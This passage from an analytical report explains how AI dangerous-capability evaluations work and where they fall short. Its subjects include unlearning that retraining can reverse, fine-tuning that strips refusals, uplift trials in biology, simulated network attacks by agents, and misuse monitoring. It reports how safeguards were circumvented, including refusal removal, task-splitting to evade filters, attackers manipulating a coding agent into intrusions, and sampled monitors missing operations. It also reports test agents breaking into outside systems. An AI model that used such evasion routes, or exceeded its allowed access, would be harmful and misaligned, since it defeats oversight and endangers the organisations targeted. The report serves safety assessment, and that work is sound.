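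They tried three unlearning methods, mainly on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Che and colleagues later used. For facts learned in pretraining, the main stage of a model's training, retraining brought the unlearned models to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Most of the information had therefore survived, although this ratio somewhat overstates how much, because it includes correct guesses. If the original scored 70% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, which is 36% of the original's accuracy. A ratio of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

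Two checks support this reading. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented random birthdays for random names and gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen them. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, not far above chance, so retraining on some of these facts does little to teach the others. In the second, they taught a model the birthdays and then had it unlearn them. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, so the test does not find hidden knowledge in every case. They suspect that facts added late in training are easier to erase than those learned in pretraining.

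However, a low score after retraining wouldn't prove that the knowledge was gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, exposing some of them might not expose the others. The test also works only for separate facts. Deeb and Roger say that it can't assess whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, because practice on some programming tasks improves performance on others. They removed skill-based questions from WMDP for the same reason. Much of what makes a model dangerous is skill, such as the ability to work out why an experiment failed, and there is no equally clean way to tell whether retraining revealed a skill or taught it.

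Later studies of factual knowledge mostly agree with them. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined six unlearning methods and found that they tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model badly. Emphasising certain keywords was enough to revive "forgotten" facts, and emphasis can't add new facts to a model.

So it's reasonable to say that the ELM variant still had most of its biology knowledge even when it scored 24%. Such a claim gets weaker as the extra training gets longer and closer to the subject of the test. With unlimited data and computing power, an attacker could train almost any model to do almost anything, and "has the capability" would then describe the attacker's resources more than the model. One sensible limit on the extra training is the point where attackers could do as well by building their own model,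 because the published model then adds nothing.

A capability claim needs to state how much extra training the testers used. Another team can check the claim that a model "answers 71% of these questions after 16 training steps on biology papers", whereas "knows hazardous biology" omits how much training was needed to get that result. A model might also rank low with no extra training and high with a lot of it. Neither ranking would be the true one, so the developer has to decide which amount of training matches the attackers it is worried about.

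### Removing refusals and adding skill

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* studied removing refusals from Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. It measured knowledge by checking which multiple-choice option, A to D, the model assigned the highest probability, so a refusal couldn't hide the answer. It measured compliance separately, using open-ended requests about biological weapons.

Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of these requests. After the researchers removed the safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%, while accuracy on WMDP's biology questions hardly changed. Refusal training had left the knowledge in place, as unlearning mostly had in the other studies.

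Removing the safeguards also showed that effective dangerous capability, which the toolkit measures as accuracy multiplied by compliance, rose with model size because larger models know more. The smallest model answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly and the largest about 85%, so at 95% compliance their scores would be 0.52 and 0.81. With the safeguards on, most of the models scored below 0.05 whatever their size. A developer that tested only the released versions would therefore have seen little sign that the larger models were more dangerous to publish.

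*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. It scores harm from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. It counts only altered models that lost no more than a tenth of their score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, to ensure that they would still be useful to an attacker. Within that limit, tampering could still raise every model's harm score above 0.74. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but early tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion gave similar results.

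The limit on lost ability matters because fine-tuning can make a model less able while making it more willing to comply. When the researchers pushed for compliance alone, one model's MMLU-Pro score (Qwen3-8B) fell from 59% to 18%. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defenses against malicious fine-tuning, also counts an attack as a failure if the model complies but is no longer fluent or useful. Multiple-choice tests can miss milder damage. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, fine-tuning made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, but accuracy on the biology questions held up. Testing a fine-tuned copy may therefore underestimate how well the original could explain something at length.

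How well a defense works depends heavily on the attacker's effort. Hossain and colleagues found that a defense called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weak attack, but the score was at least 0.82 against a full-strength one. They also cite a review that found developers often report that their defenses resist thousands of training steps or more, while independent red-teamers needed only several hundred to break the best ones. Hossain and colleagues mainly measured how readily models answer harmful requests, so their results provide little evidence about each model's knowledge of hazardous biology.

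Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it built the most dangerous versions it could by both removing refusals and adding skill. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumed attacker as a skilled team that can spend millions of dollars on computing but can't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without lowering its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA. It then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

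In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests. On open-ended questions about making biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the altered model beat the expert baseline. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had created training data for that task. They attribute most of the gain to the removal of refusals and to the browser, so less of it came from new knowledge or skill.

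The hacking version hardly improved on the original. Its gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and neither version solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing turned up helpful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early on promising approaches. Other ways of raising the score, including having the model choose the best of several next steps, added no more than four percentage points. The company therefore found almost no gap between ordinary and worst-case performance in hacking, though it had found a large one in the other domain with the same model.

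Here are some of the gaps side by side:

| Test | Before | After | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology questions, ELM variant (Che and colleagues) | 24% | 71% | Hidden knowledge became accessible |
| Compliance with requests about biological weapons, most Llama 3 models (*The Safety Gap Toolkit*) | Under 5% | Up to 95% | Refusals removed |
| Open-ended questions on biological threats, gpt-oss (Wallace and colleagues) | 0% | Above the expert baseline of about 20% | Refusals removed, browser and training added |
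| Simulated network attacks without hints, gpt-oss (Wallace and colleagues) | 0% | 0% | General weaknesses remained |
| General knowledge and reasoning, Qwen3-8B (Hossain and colleagues) | 59% | 18% | Training damaged the model |

Because the causes differ, a developer has to measure the gap separately for each model and each hazard. Adding 47 points to every biology score because the ELM variant gained 47, for example, would be wrong for any model without hidden capability.

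OpenAI used these results to judge the release. On one of the company's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the "High" level. It scored lower than o3 on the others, and about the same on tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions didn't reach "High" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

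That conclusion is well supported for attackers of the kind OpenAI described, but it is still a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, and that further pretraining, for instance on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out, might have raised the scores. One comparison makes large gains from further pretraining seem less likely. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining but not in that of o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After OpenAI removed the refusals from both models, they did about equally well in biology. This fits the idea that biological skill largely follows general ability, though halving some data is a much weaker test than removing all of it.

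### Open-weight and closed models

The maximum capability people can get from a model can depend on who holds its weights. If a developer keeps the weights and sells access, outsiders can usually only send prompts, and the developer can update its filters or close an account. Zhang notes that the developer loses these controls once people have downloaded the model. The relevant maximum for an open-weight model is therefore what someone could get from it after fine-tuning, with better tools and several years to work on it. For a closed model, it is what someone could get through the product, unless the weights leak or the company lets customers fine-tune the model.

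*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, concludes that open-weight models should trigger concern at lower scores. Closed models can have a higher threshold because their safeguards reduce the risk. This is better than assigning two capability levels to identical weights, because the model's capability stays the same however the developer releases it, and only the safety margin changes.

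The cost of tampering offers some protection, since only well-resourced groups can run and fine-tune the largest models. But as Tse and colleagues point out, one group can strip a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone else. A novice who couldn't fine-tune a model might then be able to download a version that never refuses, if they can find a computer big enough to run it. So testers of an open-weight model shouldn't assume that a novice attacker has only the version the developer released.

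Fine-tuning tests are also useful for closed models, but their results are harder to interpret. In the ELM example, fine-tuning beat the best prompting method by 33 points. If the weights are secure, that difference may greatly overstate what customers could extract, but it may also give early warning of a jailbreak that nobody has found yet. Which is more likely depends on the strength of the developer's security and filters, which the fine-tuned score doesn't measure.

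Developers of open-weight models must also decide what to compare the result with. OpenAI considered marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what is already available, and found that on most of its biology tests some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. If anything, the comparison overstated the risk gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it but not the rival models. However, they warn against relying on marginal risk alone. If each new release is only slightly more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully say it added little risk, even as the best open-weight model gradually reaches "High" or "Critical" capability.

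## Do test scores predict what people and AI agents achieve in realistic settings?

Safety depends on whether someone with the model could grow a pathogen or take over a company's network, which a quiz doesn't measure directly, even if fine-tuning raises the score. A test's criterion validity is how well it predicts the outcome it stands for, which psychologists call the criterion. For example, a university can check this for its entrance exam by comparing applicants' marks with the degrees they later earn.

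Nobody can run that check for biological weapons, so researchers use harmless stand-ins, such as a safe virus that volunteers try to produce in a laboratory. Quiz scores then have to predict the results of these trials, which in turn have to predict what would happen in a real attack. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests relying on a stand-in task only if it can explain more than, say, a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. This standard is lenient because a task could meet it and still leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

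### How to calculate uplift

The same paper defines uplift as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it)

A U of 1 means the model adds nothing. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered questions from the Virology Capabilities Test. They averaged 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% when they could also use AI models, so U was 27.7/5.1, or about 5.4.

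The ratio depends heavily on the baseline. If 55% of people succeed at a task without a model, U can't exceed 1.8, even if everyone with the model succeeds. If nobody succeeds without it, U is infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked. But a small trial can produce a baseline of zero by chance. With 76 people in the comparison group and a true success rate of 4%, there is about a 5% chance that none of them succeeds. The ratio also doesn't show how common success is, because U is 5 whether the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%.

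A variant of the formula divides the score of people with the model by the score of people alone or the model alone, whichever is higher. A result below 1 means that people with the model scored lower than the better of the two. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, another of the question sets in the study, novices with models scored 25.3% and models alone scored 49.2%. That gives 0.51, so the novices would have scored much higher by copying the models' answers.

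### Tests on which models beat experts

The Virology Capabilities Test requires test-takers to mark every correct statement in a list and none of the wrong ones, so even specialists score low. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that the best model in the original study scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own fields. METR (2026) notes that this model, OpenAI's o3, outperformed 94% of the experts.

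Newer tests give similar results. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the models that Zhang and colleagues tested averaged 41.1%, while experts averaged 31.0%. *ABC-Bench* (2026) goes beyond questions and gives AI agents tasks that combine biology with programming, such as designing DNA fragments and writing instructions for a laboratory robot. Chan and colleagues report that every agent they tested did better than the median expert.

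The experts in these comparisons worked under exam conditions. In Zhang et al., they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues. In the lab, a virologist whose experiment keeps failing can spend a week on it and ask a coworker for help. A model that beats the expert score has therefore beaten experts at answering difficult questions quickly, which is only part of their job.

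### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The core sequence of tasks was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

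The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Five people without models (6.6%) and four with them (5.2%) finished the core sequence, so U is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models finished about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had the higher completion rate in 21. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial, and estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit is more likely than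 none, but the data are compatible with either.

Hong and colleagues showed that nearly all novices can fail to finish the laboratory work even with help from models that beat virologists on a test. But the trial compared people with and without a whole group of models, so it can't show whether models with higher quiz scores give more help in the laboratory. Testing that would require separate results for weaker and stronger models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes using regression to predict uplift from benchmark scores, which would need results from many such trials.

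### Trials on a computer

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift when novices worked only on a computer. Across eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours, novices with models were "4.16×" as accurate as those without. That figure seems to be an odds ratio, since the accompanying interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. The study was also small despite its many questions. Only ten people answered all the multiple-choice and short-answer sets, including the virology test, and 47 others did the programming tasks.

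Novices showed no uplift on one of the eight sets, a long virology design task, where they scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. The organisers had given everyone the key paper, so help from a model in finding it added little. Omissions from the instructions and some refusals make this result less reliable, but it fits the idea that uplift depends on what people already have.

Earlier computer-based trials mostly found less uplift. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 produced at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement. They also describe an exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which access to a model did not significantly change the viability of attack plans. Anthropic later reported notable uplift in its own trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, which Zhang and colleagues say contributed to the company's decision to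 apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues also note that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants.

### Why the laboratory result was so much weaker

The trial may have been too small to detect a real but moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core sequence, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

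The trial is unlikely to have missed a very large effect. If models had raised the completion rate fivefold, about 25 of the 77 people would have finished instead of four. The computer-based study found a smaller effect, an odds ratio of 4.16. That would have raised the trial's completion rate from 6.6% to about 23%, which is 3.4 times as high and still above the trial's upper limit of 2.62. An effect at the bottom of the computer-based study's interval would fall within that limit. Sample size can therefore explain why the trial found no clear benefit, but probably not the whole difference between the two studies.

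Model age can't explain that difference either, because both studies used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Age could still explain why the laboratory benefit was small. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models as part of a joint analysis by RAND and SecureBio. It concludes that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

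Their best evidence comes from the DNA assembly task. Participants had to choose the right fragments from a bank of 17 and a suitable method of joining them, and they could make both choices entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several fragments, only some of which were right. The notebooks show that 33 people used the right fragments in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method. Of those 29, 12 succeeded.

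Of the 60 people, 31 went to the bench with a plan that couldn't work, and 17 of the other 29 failed despite having a workable one. If everyone had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those 29, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who spot the right fragments may also be more careful at the bench. Better plans would also have raised the success rate for only one of the three core tasks.

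The most popular explanation, that benchmarks test knowledge while laboratory work requires manual skill, does not fully fit these figures. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells, yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI, and models helped most clearly with this task. Models did badly at analysing DNA sequences, which requires no manual skill. A virology quiz can miss a weakness in sequence analysis just as easily as it can miss poor pipetting.

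Manual skill still mattered. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what sterile technique looks like. *ABC-Bench* partly tests what happens when a machine does the pipetting. In its laboratory check, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions that a liquid-handling robot followed to assemble DNA successfully. The model belongs to the same generation as those in the trial, so a model of that generation could produce a physical result. But this was a single procedure, far short of the whole sequence the novices faced.

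The remaining explanation is that novices are poor at eliciting what models can do. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using models, and that novices who deferred more to the model tended to do better. On the virology test, o3 scored 43.8% in the original study, while novices with access to o3 and other models scored 27.7%. The questions and prompts may have differed, but if the figures are comparable, the novices scored over a third lower than o3 alone, even though the test involved no laboratory work.

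In the laboratory, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded a picture to them. However, Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at cell culture. That result is weak evidence against the elicitation explanation, because people who are struggling may ask for more help, and heavy use isn't the same as skilful use. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled badly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do. If so, newer models might help novices more even if the novices don't learn to write better prompts.

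The four explanations can all be partly true. Different trials would show how much each contributes:

| Explanation | A trial that would test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The trial was too small | The same trial with many more people, or with a finer measure of progress | A clear benefit with the same models |
| The models were too old | Novices randomly assigned mid-2025 or 2026 models | More success with the 2026 models |
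| Laboratory work needs practised hands | Trained technicians or robots following the same AI advice | Much more success, though the advice hasn't changed |
| Novices elicit poorly | Skilled prompters questioning the models on behalf of half the novices | More success in that half, using the same models |

Repeating the trial on a larger scale would be hard. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold rise in the completion rate, from 6.6% to 9.2%. Measuring how far each person gets is more practical because it also counts the progress of people who don't finish.

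A trial with experienced participants would also be useful. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training may benefit more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. However, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory, so inexperience can't be the only obstacle.

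Newer models have not mastered the judgment that laboratory work requires either. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark from the company Gamow Labs that is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to the point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The test is small, each agent had one attempt per task, and the criteria treat the laboratory's own decision as correct even when another might have been reasonable. The results still suggest that a model can know the relevant facts and choose the wrong next step, even when it works without a novice.

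Even a trial that found a large benefit in the laboratory would not show that a real attack had become easier to the same degree. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about the risk of a human-caused outbreak if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood, so in their judgment risk would not rise in proportion to success in the laboratory.

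### From hacking exercises to a whole network

Because hacking is entirely digital, testers can have an AI agent attack a simulation of a whole network as well as solve isolated capture-the-flag exercises. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six of ten.

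A long attack magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose an agent has the same independent chance of success at every step, and one failure ends the attack. An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps would finish all 32 steps only 3% of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.03), while one that succeeds at 98% would finish 52% of the time. On separate exercises of the same difficulty, these agents would score 90% and 98%, a gap that looks small, especially on a benchmark close to saturation.

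The calculation is only an illustration, because real agents can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others. But it shows that the same ability can produce both a high score on exercises and a low completion rate on a network.

Long attacks may also require abilities that short exercises hardly test. Poor time management and giving up too early held gpt-oss back on OpenAI's simulated networks, but these weaknesses matter much less in a short exercise with one flag to find.

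Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The 95% interval is 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and 26% to 88% for six. If both versions of Mythos Preview really succeeded 45% of the time, their results would still differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. Even one complete run proves that the model can carry out the whole simulated attack, so the successes are stronger evidence of what the model can do than of how much it improved.

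A real company is harder to attack than the simulation. The simulation has no security team that might notice the intruder and shut it out, so an agent can set off alarms without consequence. The designers also made sure that the network can be attacked from start to finish, which may not be possible on a well-maintained network. A completed run is therefore evidence that a model could take over a poorly defended network of a similar kind, but much weaker evidence that it could take over a well-defended one. It also doesn't measure uplift, which would require comparing human hackers with and without the model.

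### Two different gaps

In both biology and cybersecurity, short tests leave out much of what makes a long task difficult, and good scores on them are compatible with frequent failure. The causes of this gap differ. In the biology trial, a novice had to apply the model's knowledge and might ask the wrong question, fail to notice a bad answer or contaminate the cells. In the network simulation, the agent acted on its own and could see at once whether a command had worked. Better models should therefore lead fairly directly to more completed attacks in cybersecurity, while in biology novices' mistakes may offset some of the improvement.

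The main dividing line may be between digital and physical work. Choosing DNA fragments is a biology task, but a model can do it entirely on a computer, like a hacking task, and Rodriguez and colleagues' findings suggest that newer models make fewer mistakes at it. Chan and colleagues conclude from their review that AI currently helps more with digital tasks than with physical ones. As laboratory robots take over more of the physical work, the gap in biology may become more like the one in cybersecurity.

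Developers have started to build biology tests that are closer to laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data instead of the tidy charts in scientific papers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory evaluation in which OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation. These tests may well predict laboratory results better than a virology quiz, but a simulated laboratory can't show how often a real novice would ruin the experiment.

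For now, no single rule can convert test scores into real-world ability in both virology and hacking. Novices' struggles in the laboratory are some evidence that a high virology score overstates real-world ability, at least for mid-2025 models and inexperienced users. It would be a mistake to assume the same about a high hacking score when the model has already completed a simulated attack without human help.

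## What does monitoring a deployed model show about its capability?

After a model is released, its developer can observe some attempts to use it against real targets, without having to simulate an attacker or build a harmless stand-in for a pathogen or a company network. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for the company's risk assessments. But a developer doesn't choose who attempts what and sees only part of what happens, so it can't easily infer the model's capability from its findings.

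### What monitoring observes

Most monitoring starts when a classifier, usually a small model trained to recognise harmful content, flags a request. If a filter then blocks the exchange, the flag shows what the user wanted but not whether the model could have provided it.

Investigators can also examine a whole account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says that its investigators review activity to work out what a user was doing, and that some of their leads come from outside partners and public sources. An account's history can reveal a purpose that no single message does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud case in which a company had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and each conversation looked like ordinary role-play.

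AI agents leave the most informative records, because the developer can often see each command an agent ran and whether it worked. In a chat about laboratory work, the developer sees the model's advice but usually not what the user did with it.

Developers often publish their monitoring findings as counts. Anthropic, for example, banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That number depends on what the models can do, but also on how many people tried to misuse them and how hard the company looked for those people.

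### Why a count doesn't measure ability

A simple formula separates these influences:

expected detected successes = attempts × chance of success × chance of detection

In symbols, this is N × p × d. Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds with all the safeguards on, and d is the chance that the developer notices a success. With invented numbers, a capable model and a weak one can produce the same count:

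| | Capable model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (N) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success (p) | 40% | 2% |
| Chance of detection (d) | 25% | 50% |
| Expected detected successes | 10 | 10 |

The developer might sell the capable model only to vetted customers, so few attackers get access, and those who do are good at hiding their work. Anyone can use the weak model, and the attackers who use it are clumsier. An attempt with the capable model is 20 times as likely to succeed as one with the weak model, but the developer should expect to detect ten successful attempts with each model.

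The developer would have to divide the count by N × d to get p, and it rarely knows N or d. Even p doesn't measure the model's ability alone, since it also depends on the attacker's skill and on how often the safeguards let an attempt through.

Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents. If it now finds more incidents, that may be because it is looking in more places.

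The chance of detection also depends on how many exchanges an operation involves. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that some of Anthropic's internal monitors read only a sample of traffic. A monitor that reads a random 1% of exchanges has about a 10% chance of reading at least one from an operation of ten, and a 99% chance if the operation runs to 500. It may still miss signs of misuse in the exchanges it reads. In one Iranian malware operation, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks.

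A developer can estimate d by having its own staff imitate attackers and measuring the share that the monitors catch. It can also compare two independent searches of the same records. If the first search finds 30 cases and the second finds 20, with 10 in common, the first found half of the second's cases, which suggests that its d is about 50% and that there are about 60 cases in total. This estimate of d is probably too high, because cases that are hard for one search to find are often hard for the other.

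### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance and biology. The users worked with Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. All five biology cases involve working scientists who got around the company's access controls, and Anthropic does not claim any of them intended harm.

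| Research | Model named | What Claude did | How the safeguards responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | None | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original request for help with a grant application |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Helped to plan studies and analyse data over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
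| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Opus 5 | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Venom toxins, with the stated aim of finding medicines | None | Helped to build a catalogue of toxins and software that generates new variants | Largely allowed it |
| Redesign of various toxins for a national programme | None | Helped with the design work and with progress reports | Largely allowed it |

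The orthopoxvirus case is the best evidence of ability, because Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans. It shows that the model can write a full application quickly. It does not show whether the experiments would work. It also does not show whether the scientist would have written a better application alone, because monitoring, unlike an uplift trial, has no comparison group.

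In the bird flu case, Anthropic examined the exchanges and estimated that Claude's help was mainly clerical and gave limited uplift. Anthropic adds that this fits its view that the two models cannot do expert-level biology. Investigators' existing beliefs about a model can influence how they judge its help, so the case is a weaker check on the earlier tests than it first appears.

Those earlier tests found that 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well short of being able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. This finding is compatible with the stricter protections on Opus 4, which Anthropic describes as a precaution, because safeguards at the time were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic says the evidence on its current models no longer supports the same assurance about experts. The Opus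 5 case is consistent with that change but doesn't establish how much the model could help.

Anthropic also says that evaluations are evidence of capability but can't show that anyone would use that capability to develop a biological weapon. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* applies this statement to the five cases, but unlike evaluations, the cases show more about what real scientists wanted from the models than about the limits of what the models can do. None of them shows that anyone used Claude's help in a weapon. Anthropic presents them as evidence that state-linked groups are evading its controls to do dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons, and says they are not evidence of an imminent threat.

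The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's report before its release and called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. His description goes beyond what Anthropic has published. Outsiders can't easily tell whether he is right, because the company withholds the names of the institutions, the countries and some of the biological agents.

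The cases also can't show how common such work is, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A company also can't see what users do with other companies' models. The platform behind the chikungunya work used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and Anthropic couldn't follow them there.

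Safeguards affect which models appear in the misuse record. The bird flu researcher ended up on weaker models because the stronger ones had stricter filters. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models. These include Mythos 5, which Anthropic described at its release as the most capable model it had ever trained. Only a few trusted partners can use it, while the public version, Fable 5, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Ranking models by number of misuse cases would therefore put older, weaker models above the company's strongest. This ranking differs from the one capability tests give only because access and safeguards differ between models.

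### Attacks on real networks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming agent, into trying to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They succeeded in a few cases. Unusually, they used AI to carry out the attacks as well as to advise on them.

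The campaign is an imperfect measure of the agent's ability. The small number of successes might mean that the agent was unreliable, or that most of the targets had good defences. The attackers were skilled and had their own methods, so a success doesn't show what the agent could have done for a beginner. The account also comes from the company that sells the model, which has an interest in showing that it catches attackers and in how powerful its product appears.

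Anthropic's later cases describe what agents did in more detail. One group of criminals went from a stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another operation, criminals collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. A confirmed break-in shows that the criminals, their tools and the model could together defeat that target's defences, but not how much of the success came from the model.

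In July 2026, agents that developers were testing broke into the systems of outside organisations. This showed that the agents could attack real targets nobody had prepared for them, which planned tests on closed practice networks had not shown. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and cites the disclosure of such incidents as its reason.

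Outcomes are harder to observe when a project continues outside the computer. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, and Anthropic learned of the apparent failure of a test firing because the group came back within hours to ask what went wrong. If the rocket had worked, the group would have had less reason to return. Monitoring may therefore reveal failures in physical projects more readily than successes, even though successes matter most for judging a dangerous capability.

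### What an empty record means

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging of flags, so the record of flags would have been empty whatever the contractors had done.

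Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors wrote in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The hundreds of red-teaming transcripts show that the search could recognise harmful content, but its detection rate can't be calculated without knowing how many such transcripts it missed.

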